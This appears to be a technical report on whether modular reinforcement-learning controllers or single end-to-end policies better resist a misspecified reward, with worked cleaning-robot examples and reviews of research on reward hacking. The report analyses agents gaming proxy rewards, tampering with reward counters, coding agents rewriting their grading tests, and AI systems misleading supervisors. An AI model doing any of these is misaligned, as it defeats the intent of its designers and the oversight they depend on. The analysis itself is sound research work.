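# Modular controllers with several value heads versus single policies: which better resists a misspecified reward?

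## What is being compared, and how a proxy reward can take over an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the results with a number called the reward, and adjusting the program to increase its total future reward. The designer writes the reward or learns it from data, but it is usually only a proxy reward, an approximation of what the designer wants. What the designer wants, measured separately, is the true objective. Training can raise the proxy reward while the true objective stalls or falls, which is called proxy-reward capture here and "reward hacking" or "overoptimisation" in most of the literature. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists other near-synonyms, including reward gaming and specification gaming.

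Some remedies for a misspecified reward improve the reward itself, but this report considers those that change how the agent is built. A monolithic policy is one network trained end to end on one combined reward. A modular controller consists of components with their own objectives or roles, and a rule merges their outputs into a single action or answer. This design is meant to make a fault in one component's reward less likely to control the whole agent. Whether it does so at matched size (equality in some stated resource, such as parameters or training data) is hard to settle, partly because people use "modular" for several different designs.

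### Reward, policy and value

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates its effect with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

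A value function predicts the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The designer specifies the reward, and the agent learns a value function to forecast it.

Many agents learn by actor-critic training, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. After each action, the training algorithm computes

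δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. This is the amount by which the outcome beat the critic's forecast. If δ is positive, the algorithm makes the action more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. It also moves the critic's forecast towards what happened. Everything the actor learns about its task arrives through r and V, so if the designer's intention is missing from the reward, nothing else in the loop supplies it.

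### Four designs, and what "modular" can mean

The designs below run from least to most separated.

| Design | Training reward | Value estimates | Weights | What produces the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic policy | One combined number | One | One network, or an actor and a critic | The policy |
| Value heads on a shared trunk | One per objective, summed for the policy | One per objective | Lower layers in common | The policy |
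| Separate value networks | One per objective | One per objective | Separate | An arbiter |
| Role pipeline | One shared final reward, or one per role | None needed | Separate for each role | The last module in the chain |

A **monolithic policy** can serve many objectives if they are first combined into one score, as when language-model training merges several reward channels. It can also have more than one output, as when an actor and critic share a network with two heads, one for the policy and one for the value. This design is common, and Murphy notes that such a network needs a single loss function to train all its parameters. The two heads do not make the agent modular in the sense relevant here, because both are trained on the same reward.

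**Value heads on a shared trunk** split the critic's forecast by objective. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives a recipe for converting ordinary actor-critic methods to this design. The critic gets one output per reward component, each output learns from its own component, and the policy improves against their weighted sum. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ, then so is the action value, Q = Σ wᵢQᵢ, because expectations add. Perfectly accurate heads would therefore give the policy the same values as a single-output critic. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to help designers see which component drives a decision. That may help someone catch a bad reward, but it does not by itself change what the agent optimises.

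**Separate value networks** go further by removing the common policy. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a version in which each subagent has its own reward function and sends its action values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests such an agent in a grid world with four resources and four bodily needs. Each of the agent's four networks received all the observations but was rewarded for only one need. The monolithic agent used for comparison received a single reward computed from all four needs. That reward resolves conflicts between needs before learning, while the modular agent resolves them after learning, by summing its networks' action values.

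Under Q-learning, a standard training method, each network predicts the return it would get if it controlled every later action. But the arbiter takes all the networks into account when choosing actions, so the sum of their predictions need not be the value of anything the whole agent can do. Russell and Zimdars found that local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behaviour for this reason, whereas Sarsa, which learns the value of the actions the agent really takes, yields a globally optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for the sum of the subagents' rewards. If one of those rewards is wrong, the policy is optimal for the wrong sum, which is what a designer worried about capture wants to avoid.

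The boundary between heads and networks is also blurry. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) assign a separate learning agent to each part of a game's reward and add up the agents' action values. But they allow the agents to share lower layers, and they note that the collection can equally be seen as one agent with multiple heads. In one of their tests, the modular and monolithic learners had the same network and differed only in the layer at which the training error entered. What the heads estimate distinguishes these designs better than how they are wired. MacGlashan's heads all estimate future reward under one common policy, while in van Seijen's main formulation each head estimates it under the policy that would be best for that head's own reward.

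A **role pipeline** divides the work instead of the reward. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) studies two of these, both built from language models. In one, a decomposer splits a question into sub-questions and a much smaller solver answers them. In the other, a query generator writes a search, a retriever fetches a passage and a reader answers from it. Each trainable module has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a pretrained model, so training changes separate parameters for each module. But they all learn from the same reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. Such a pipeline therefore can't test whether modularity helps by giving each part its own objective, and agents that sum action values provide little evidence about whether it helps to confine each part to a job.

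### A robot that makes its own dust

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a fictional office-cleaning robot and observed that, if rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may create messes to clean. In a version with invented numbers, ten units of dust settle in an office every hour, and the robot earns one point per unit it collects. It earns 10 points an hour by cleaning, but 40 by repeatedly emptying its own dust bin onto the floor and collecting the contents again. The designer wants dust gone from the office, and on that measure cleaning scores 10 an hour and spilling scores 0.

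Let γ be 0.9 per hour, and suppose the robot has learned to clean. Its critic forecasts a value of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. One day, through random exploration, the robot tips out its bin and spends the hour collecting the spill. Then δ = 40 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = +30, and training makes spilling more likely. Once spilling has become a habit, the critic's forecast rises to 400. An hour of ordinary cleaning now gives δ = 10 + 0.9 × 400 − 400 = −30, so training suppresses the behaviour the designer wanted. No component has malfunctioned, and the critic's forecasts are accurate both before and after the habit changes.

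If the designer had split the objectives and added two more heads, one for battery charge and one for breakage, those heads would probably not distinguish spilling from cleaning, because both actions run the same motor and neither breaks anything.

| Per hour | Cleaning | Spilling and re-collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Dust head | +10 | +40 |
| Battery head | −2 | −2 |
| Breakage head | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 38 |
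| True objective: dust removed from the office | 10 | 0 |

The two new heads give cleaning and spilling identical scores, so they cancel out of the comparison whatever their weights, and spilling scores higher by 30 times the weight on dust. If spilling did drain the battery faster, the battery head would score it lower, but by an amount unrelated to the dirt on the floor. A head that measured the dust remaining in the room would solve the problem. But a designer who thought of that measure could also add it to a monolithic agent's reward, so the improvement would come from the better reward, not from the division into modules.

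### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

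J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do with cleaning and spilling. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that increases the proxy reward cannot decrease the true reward.

Their main theorem says that this safety is almost never available. The abstract puts it loosely: over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The exact statement has two exceptions. In any finite environment, over the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), an unhackable pair must either

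- include a trivial reward, meaning one that gives every policy the same expected return, or
- be equivalent, meaning that the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

A trivial proxy teaches nothing, and an equivalent one is for this purpose the true reward already. Every proxy in between is hackable.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the rewards as weights. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies in which return increases fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some step increases one return and decreases the other, and the agent can take that step if the set of policies has any volume. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to policies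 that are nearly deterministic.

A finite set of policies can tolerate more errors in the proxy, as a second cleaning-robot example, from Skalse and colleagues, shows. The robot must decide which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the owner never rank any two of the eight fixed choices of rooms in opposite orders. If it rewards only the attic, they disagree about one pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the owner ranks them the other way round. The two-room proxy also fails if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on that proxy and 0.5 for the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful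 unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies with at least two distinct patterns of visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the visit frequencies do not all lie on one line, but otherwise leaves the result unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition behind their theorem arguably too strict and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, even though training is unlikely to find it. Their example is a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They also cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to predict whether a particular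 trained policy will do well or badly.

Laidlaw and co-workers give a less strict definition that is closer to what designers worry about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and the policy that is optimal for the proxy must score lower on the true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is ordinary cleaning, the dust robot meets the second condition, since its proxy-optimal policy scores 0 and ordinary cleaning scores 10. It plausibly meets the first too, because collecting more dust during ordinary cleaning does leave less dust in the office.

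Neither definition depends on the agent's architecture. Hackability is a relation between two rewards over a set of policies, so dividing the agent into modules leaves the dust reward as hackable as before. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. If modularity protects against capture with the rewards held fixed, it must do so in one of these two ways, by making it harder for training to reach or keep a policy that spills.

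### Three failures that look alike

A robot that spills dust all day may have arrived there in different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

**The reward is wrong.** The dust robot, as described, has this problem, and more training makes it worse. Amodei and colleagues place the robot among the cases where maximising the stated objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

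**The reward is right and the value estimate is wrong.** Suppose the robot earns points for dust removed from the office, so that spilling earns nothing, but the critic has been trained on few spills and greatly overestimates the points they lead to. The actor then shifts towards the actions the critic overrates. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this feedback loop as the source of overestimation, and the base algorithm they use counters it by training two critics and using the lower prediction. With several heads, taking the lower prediction separately for each component pushes the total too low, so they take every component from whichever critic has the lower total. None of this would help the first robot, because both its critics would correctly predict 400. In practice, one can often tell the cases apart by comparing predicted and received reward, since the agent receives less than predicted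 if the critic overrated the action but the predicted amount if the reward itself is wrong.

Dulberg et al. and van Seijen et al. both train agents on rewards that they treat as correct, and test which agent learns faster or more reliably. An advantage in these experiments is evidence about learning and value estimates, but only indirect evidence about resistance to a misspecified reward.

**The agent tampers with the reward signal.** Here the robot leaves the dust alone and jams the counter in its bin so that it runs continuously. Amodei and colleagues note that any reward, however abstract, must be computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with enough reach could interfere with it. This is usually called "wireheading". Wang and colleagues place this kind of exploit at the top of a four-level scale and include coding agents that rewrite the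 tests that grade them. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking in which the corrupted signal is the proxy. They consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

The distinction is still worth keeping for modular designs. A second dust counter elsewhere in the robot would reveal that the first had jammed, because their readings would differ. It would not help against spilling, because both counters would accurately read 40.

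## The case for separately trained modules

Supporters of modular controllers point out that a designer can seldom tell in advance which part of a reward is wrong. They want an agent in which a faulty objective does limited damage, is detected early and is easy to remove. Some of their arguments apply even to a single network with separate value heads, while others apply only to modules with their own inputs, actions and weights.

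### Limiting the influence of one objective

If an arbiter adds up the modules' action values, a faulty module contributes one term of the sum. A designer who bounds every term knows before training the most harm a fault can do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cleaning robot has four heads, for dust, battery charge, breakage and noise, and each head scores every action between 0 and 1. The dust reward still wrongly counts dust collected instead of dust removed. The robot can clean normally, tip out the office plant pots and vacuum up the soil, or empty its own bin and collect the contents again. Without an upper limit, each trick would score 2.0 on dust, four times the 0.5 for cleaning. The limit cuts each trick's score to 1.0.

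| | Ordinary cleaning | Tipping out plant pots | Emptying the bin and re-collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, limited to 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Battery | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Breakage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Noise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Sum with the limit** | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| **Sum with no limit on dust** | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The limit protects the plant pots because the three sound heads together score cleaning 1.1 higher than tipping, and a head bounded between 0 and 1 can favour one action over another by at most 1. No fault in the dust reward could therefore reverse this choice. Without the limit, tipping wins once its dust score passes 1.6, since the sound heads can subtract only a limited amount.

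Let D be the total amount by which the sound heads favour the intended action over the exploit. With the limit, the exploit loses whenever D is greater than 1. For the bin trick D is 0, so the robot empties its bin with or without the limit. Bounded heads protect against exploits with side effects that some other head measures, but do little against other exploits.

Having one head in four also doesn't hold a faulty objective to a quarter of the influence. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence by deleting it from the summed value and measuring how far this changes the direction in which the policy would adjust its action:

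Iᵢ = β‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the sum without component i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and β is a step size. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is wᵢQᵢ, a component's influence depends on how steeply its value changes from one action to the next, not on its overall level. In one of their examples, a component contributes a large value but has hardly any influence, because the agent receives most of that value whatever it does. If the battery, breakage and noise heads score most of the robot's options about equally, the dust head determines most of the robot's choices.

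### Clipping the rewards of a single policy

There is an obvious reply, which is that the limit protects the plant pots and the modules have nothing to do with it. A designer can clip each reward component, add up the clipped components and train a monolithic policy on the total. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 0.1 per step, the most a component can contribute to the return is

0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

Every component then contributes between 0 and 1, as each head did in the table. A single policy trained to maximise this total would leave the plant pots alone and empty its bin, as the modular robot does.

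I think this reply defeats the argument from limited influence, at least where the fault lies in the reward.

 

Separate value heads still have a smaller advantage when the reward is right but the value estimate is wrong. A single critic predicts a total that can correctly be anywhere from 0 to 4, so bounding its output still allows an error about dust much larger than 1. MacGlashan and colleagues tried a similar constraint on a simulated lunar lander. Crashing can only lower the score, so its value can't be positive, yet the crash head's predictions wavered around zero once the agent had learned to land. The researchers forced those predictions to stay negative, which can't be done for one component if the critic outputs only a total. The predictions became easier to interpret, but the agent learned no better.

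### Narrow rewards, inputs and actions

Confining a module can prevent it from carrying out an exploit, whereas clipping changes how much reward the exploit earns. Confinement is one of the two options that Skalse and colleagues do not rule out when the rewards stay fixed.

If the dust module controls the robot's wheels and suction but has no command to open the bin, it cannot learn to spill the dust, whatever its reward. A single policy needs that command because the robot has to empty its bin somewhere, and a clipped reward does not stop it from opening the bin in the middle of the office. In the modular robot, a second module opens the bin, and its reward depends on waste reaching the rubbish container. Separating the rewards matters as much as separating the controls, because if both modules learned from the dust count, training could teach one to spill dust for the other to collect.

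One proposal applies the same reasoning to an advanced AI system that makes plans and reports on them to people. Suppose the system is designing a solar panel, and training has made it put too much weight on the panel's success. If one reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, that reward can reinforce misleading the supervisors whenever doing so helps the project. The proposal would train the part that chooses words on a separate signal for clear and honest communication, so that progress on the panel never reinforces a misleading sentence.

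The proposal is modelled on birdsong. The part of a bird's brain that controls the song should receive more reward the better the song sounds. But the part that chooses between practising and looking for food should receive more reward for practising when the song is bad. A single reward signal can't serve both parts, because a bad song has to lower one reward and raise the other.

This is an argument about incentives, with no experiment behind it. It also has a gap, because a signal for honesty is itself a proxy reward. If human raters supply it, the word-choosing part may learn to sound honest to them. Separation removes the incentive from the solar panel but not the one from the raters. The planning part could also pass on false information, which the other part would then report in good faith. According to the proposal, an obvious way for the design to fail is that parts with different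 goals may start to trick or interfere with one another.

A module that cannot observe whether anyone is watching can't learn to behave well only when watched, which is a real advantage of narrow inputs. But a dust module that receives only its bin counter's reading can't distinguish spilled dust from settled dust, even with a better reward. The experiment by Dulberg and colleagues does not test this argument, since all four of their networks received the full set of observations.

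### Disagreement as a warning

A critic with one output would give cleaning 2.6 and tipping out the plant pots 2.0. Four heads would also show that tipping gains 0.5 on dust and loses 0.8 on breakage. Because a modular controller compares action values only when it chooses an action, a monitor can inspect the conflict before the robot moves. The monitor could halt the robot whenever one head scores an action higher than the alternative but the other heads' combined score for it is at least 1 lower. This rule would stop the robot from tipping out the pots even if the dust head had no limit and tipping had the higher total.

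The same rule would miss the emptied bin, on which the other heads give no warning. It would also raise false alarms, because heads for different objectives conflict in ordinary work. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted influence over time for a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward dominated the walker's decisions except at two points, where the penalty for falling took over. At one point the walker was right to avoid falling into a pit, and at the other it stood still because it had met an obstacle it couldn't pass. The pattern of influence was the same both times, so somebody had to look at the behaviour to tell the sensible decision from the failure to make progress. Disagreement among several heads that estimate the same objective would be a clearer signal, because those heads should agree, but it would miss any mistake they all share.

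Clipping can't supply this information, but a designer doesn't need separate modules to get it. The walker had one policy, with several heads on its critic. A designer with a monolithic agent can also log each reward component as it arrives, and would see the robot's dust reward rise from 10 to 40 an hour. Heads can give an earlier signal because they forecast the reward before the robot acts. But the dust head has to learn that spilling increases the reward before it can forecast this, so the first spills would probably go unnoticed either way.

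### Finding and repairing a faulty component

The best practical evidence for separate value estimates is that they help diagnose problems. On the lunar lander task, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each head's forecast with the reward the agent then received. Most matched well, but the forecast for landing stayed flat near the end of an episode while the actual return did not. The researchers traced this to the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so it couldn't use them to predict how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the lander stopped moving, and the forecast improved markedly. With a single critic, they could have seen that the total was off, but not which component to investigate.

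Their work on the walker involves something closer to a reward problem. Early in training, a walker falls far more often than it makes progress, so it can learn to stand still. The researchers found the cause by examining the heads, which showed that the falling penalty dominated decisions and that the forecasts for forward progress were close to zero. They then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, walkers trained this way made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 training steps.

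Neither case involves proxy-reward capture. The walker's reward was adequate, since the agent eventually learned a good policy without the new schedule, which only sped up learning. The comparison that exposed the lander's problem would not expose the dust robot's, because the critic's forecast of 400 is accurate. A separate dust head makes it easy to check whether that forecast is plausible, but the designer has to know that honest cleaning can't be worth more than 100 once any backlog of dust is gone.

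The diagnostic need not reduce performance. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their divided critic with the original on eight simulated control tasks. A straightforward conversion did significantly worse than the original. After they changed how the paired critics produce a forecast and used a training method that handles conflicts between heads, the divided version slightly outperformed the original overall.

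Separate heads also speed up part of the repair once somebody has found the fault. Suppose the robot has learned to spill, and earns 40 an hour for dust while losing 2 for battery use. A single critic values this at 38 / (1 − 0.9) = 380. If the designer deletes the dust reward, the correct value becomes −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, but the critic has to learn it. Even at the highest possible learning rate, each update only replaces the old value V with −2 + 0.9V, and the value is still above zero after 28 updates. With separate heads, the designer can set the weight on dust to zero, which immediately makes the total −20.

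One proposal would give advanced AI systems a vector of rewards and a value head for each component, but keep a single policy. One of its main aims is quick correction. The policy would keep its old habits for a while, which the proposal accepts because it assumes that the agent evaluates its plans before carrying them out. The agent would still come up with old ideas but would no longer rate them highly. The proposal estimates that this design would add a few per cent to the computation, while separate policies would require several times as much. An ordinary actor-critic agent acts straight from its policy without evaluating plans first, so it would go on spilling until further training changed the habit. An arbiter that chooses directly by action values would change its choices immediately.

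Replacing a module without retraining the others is harder than setting a weight to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that their heads predict reward only under the current policy, so trying new weights does not show what the agent would do after retraining with them. Separate networks trained with Sarsa have a similar problem, because a new dust module changes what the whole agent does and makes the other networks' predictions out of date. Networks trained with local Q-learning avoid this because each network's values don't depend on what the others do, which is also why Russell and Zimdars found their joint behaviour suboptimal. Neither of these two methods gives a designer modules that both remain valid when another module changes and have values that describe the agent's real behaviour.

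### Would narrow training produce less reward-seeking?

Recent work on language-model training suggests another possible advantage, though this is an inference, since that work is not about modular controllers. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and co-authors (2026), proposes a method called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. If so, modules that each train on a narrow range of tasks might learn to seek reward less.

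A simpler model shows why variety could matter. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the same question, describes a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. On any one task, the model's expected reward is

J = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward on a given attempt, a is its expected reward when it does, and b is its expected reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. If training adjusts p through a logistic function, the pressure on p is proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more than the local skill does. But p starts out tiny, so the pressure is weak at first, and meanwhile practice improves the local skill and may close the gap.

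Adding tasks can change the outcome of this race if reasoning about reward transfers between tasks and local skills do not. Each new task then strengthens the general habit of reasoning about reward, while each local skill improves only through its own task. Above some critical number of tasks, the general habit wins, and that number is higher if the habit was rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* presents this as a hypothesis about real training and warns against taking the details of its model too seriously.

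If the critical number of tasks were 50, one policy trained on 100 tasks would become a reward-seeker, while ten modules trained on ten tasks each would not. This works only if the designer divides the agent by task. If four networks have different rewards but all train on the same 100 tasks, each still exceeds the critical number, and a shared trunk could spread reward-seeking from one module to another. Even dividing by task is no guarantee, because in *Physics of RL* reward-seeking can win on a single task if its early advantage is large enough or its skill improves fast enough. A module can also undergo proxy-reward capture without reasoning about reward, as the dust robot does.

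Evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, but did not find it. Both studies followed a single model through its training, but the inference about modules would require comparing models trained on few tasks with models trained on many.

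## The case for one policy trained end to end

Clipping each reward limits the influence of a faulty objective on a single policy, just as bounding each module's value does in a modular controller. Supporters of a single policy can generalise this point. If the modules' values are accurate and the arbiter adds them up, the modular agent learns what a single policy would learn from the summed reward, including its faults. Modules can resist a bad reward only by breaking this equivalence, and some ways of breaking it make the agent worse even when every reward is correct.

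### Why adding up exact heads changes nothing

Let the reward be a weighted sum, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ, and hold the policy fixed. The action value is the expected discounted total of future rewards, so

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The second line follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The last line follows because each remaining expectation is the value of one objective under the same policy. State values add in the same way, so δ, the quantity that drives actor-critic training, equals Σ wᵢδᵢ.

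The cleaning robot example confirms this. With all weights at 1 and γ = 0.9, a robot that has learned to clean spills its dust for the first time.

| | Value of cleaning | δ after the first spill |
|---|---|---|
| Dust head | 100 | +30 |
| Battery head | −20 | 0 |
| Breakage head | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the heads | 80 | +30 |
| Single critic trained on the summed reward | 80 | +30 |

Rewards affect the actor only through δ, so both critics make spilling more likely by the same amount. If the two robots started with the same actor and had the same random draws, they would keep behaving identically.

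The derivation assumes exact values, a weighted sum, one discount factor and one policy that every head evaluates. It also assumes that both agents have the same information and actions. A modular design can behave differently from the single policy only if at least one of these assumptions doesn't hold.

Exactness is the easiest to lose, since learned heads always contain errors. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this effect when they converted a critic into several heads in a straightforward way and it performed worse than the original. But an error protects against capture only if it makes the exploit look worse than honest behaviour, and there is no general reason to expect errors to do that.

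A designer can also replace the sum with a nonlinear rule, such as taking the lowest value among the heads. The same choice arises when language-model training merges several reward channels. Withholding information or actions is the confinement argument again, and it is a valid argument for modular controllers. The remaining case is separate training, in which each module may learn the value of a different policy.

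The equivalence also helps in judging experiments. If the monolithic agent's reward is not the sum of the modules' rewards, a comparison changes the objective as well as the architecture. This happened in the grid world of Dulberg and colleagues, where an agent's reward was the reduction in a measure of unmet need. Each module's measure was the square of one need's deviation from its target. The monolithic agent's measure was the square root of the sum of all four deviations' fourth powers. If one need is off by 4 and the rest are satisfied, both total 16. If all four are off by 2, the modules' measures still add up to 16, but the monolithic agent's measure is 8. The monolithic agent therefore had a stronger incentive to deal with the worst need first, which may explain some of the difference in behaviour.

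According to Dulberg and colleagues, one reason to combine objectives late is that their relative importance may be unknown or may change. But their arbiter simply added up the action values, which fixed the weights at 1 in advance.

### When each module plans as if it were in charge

An example with invented numbers shows how separate training can go wrong. An agent has two modules, A and B, and chooses between two actions. "Safe" gives each module a reward of 6 and ends the task. "Middle" gives no immediate reward and leads to a second choice, where going left gives 10 to A alone and going right gives 10 to B alone. Rewards are not discounted.

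| | Module A | Module B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Middle, as local Q-learning values it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle, then left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle, then right | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In Q-learning, a module values an action at the immediate reward plus the best value available in the next state. After "middle", the best next step is left for A and right for B, so each module values "middle" at 10. The arbiter adds these to get 20, compares that with 12, and picks "middle". The agent can't go both ways, so it gets 10 instead of the 12 it could have had. More training data would not help, because each module's value is correct for an agent controlled by that module alone.

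This is why Russell and Zimdars found local Q-learning suboptimal. In Sarsa, a module uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the arbiter breaks the tie by going left, A learns that "middle" is worth 10 and B learns that it is worth 0. If the arbiter chooses at random, both learn 5. The total is 10 either way, so the arbiter picks "safe", provided the agent tries "middle" often enough during training to learn its value. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain that, in general, a module needs to learn from the actions the whole agent chooses because the module does not control the policy.

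This correction weakens the case for modular controllers. Sarsa works because all the modules evaluate the same policy, which restores the equivalence with a single policy, so any fault in the summed reward affects both in the same way. Local Q-learning makes the agent behave differently from a single policy, but the difference depends on which next actions each module rates highest, which has no particular connection with whether a reward is faulty.

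### Agents stuck between goals

The same overestimate can stop an agent from acting at all. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call modules "advisors" and describe local Q-learning as egocentric planning. They define an attractor as a state x in which

maxₐ Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ(x, a) < γ Σⱼ wⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(x, a).

The left side is the highest total value, summed over the modules, of any single action. The right side is what the sum of the modules' value estimates would be if the agent waited one step and then took each module's highest-valued action. This sum is inflated because those actions may be incompatible.

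In the simplest example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can pursue one of two goals, either of which ends the task, or stay put. Suppose the goals give rewards of 3 and 1, with γ = 0.9. Pursuing the larger goal is worth 3. Staying put appears to be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.6, because each module's estimate assumes that the agent will pursue that module's goal next. The agent therefore stays put at every step and never receives a reward. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide between food and water. But the agent can get stuck even when one goal is better than the other, as it is here, and adding randomness does not free it.

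They found the same trap in navigation. If moving towards any one of three fruits takes the modular agent further from the other two, the agent drives into a wall forever whenever γ is above 0.5. A single policy trained on the summed reward avoids this trap because its value function adds up the rewards before looking for the best action.

Laroche and colleagues also tested several kinds of modular agent in Pac-Boy, a maze game in which the agent gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two ghosts. Each place where a fruit could appear had its own advisor. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, but with γ = 0.4 it played almost optimally.

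Lowering γ is therefore one remedy. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is 1/3, at which a reward five steps away counts for less than half of one per cent of its value. Such a short-sighted agent is also sensitive to noise in its rewards. When the researchers added noise, the egocentric agent did worse than a far-sighted alternative that faced noise of 100 times the variance.

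That alternative is empathic planning, in which each advisor learns the value of the actions the arbiter actually takes, much as in Sarsa. If every advisor observes the full state, the method converges to the optimal policy for the summed reward. This guarantee doesn't hold when advisors have narrower inputs, because an advisor can't work out what the arbiter will do from partial information. That weakens the case for modular controllers, since narrow inputs are one of their main attractions. The problem may be mild in practice. The Pac-Boy advisors observed only the agent's position and whether their own fruit was still there, yet the empathic agent learned a near-optimal policy within 10 training epochs.

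The modular side can also cite the single learners' results in the same game, where a standard deep Q-network with clipped rewards remained far from optimal and sometimes ran into ghosts. Another experiment suggests why dividing the value can help. Laroche and colleagues trained small networks on only 1,000 examples to predict values on a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. The true optimal return, which depends on the best route through all the fruits, was harder to learn than the egocentric value, which adds up each fruit's discounted distance separately. Giving each fruit its own output made learning faster still. The egocentric agent would have done worse with perfect predictions, but its simpler target was easier to approximate with little data.

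These are advantages in learning from correct rewards, and they depend on the discount factor. Dulberg and colleagues likewise added up the values of separate Q-learners, and they set γ to 0.5 because that suited the monolithic agent best. The three-fruit trap disappears at γ = 0.5, so their results give little evidence of how the same modular agent would do on tasks that require long-term planning.

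### Rewards with no common scale

Adding up values makes sense only if a point from one module is worth as much as a point from another. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), which considers how to combine several agents' rewards, points out that doubling one reward may change which policy is best for the sum without changing any agent's own best policy. This makes scaling errors hard to find in a modular controller. A dust module whose reward is ten times too large behaves well when a designer tests it alone, and the mistake shows only when the arbiter adds its values to those of the other modules.

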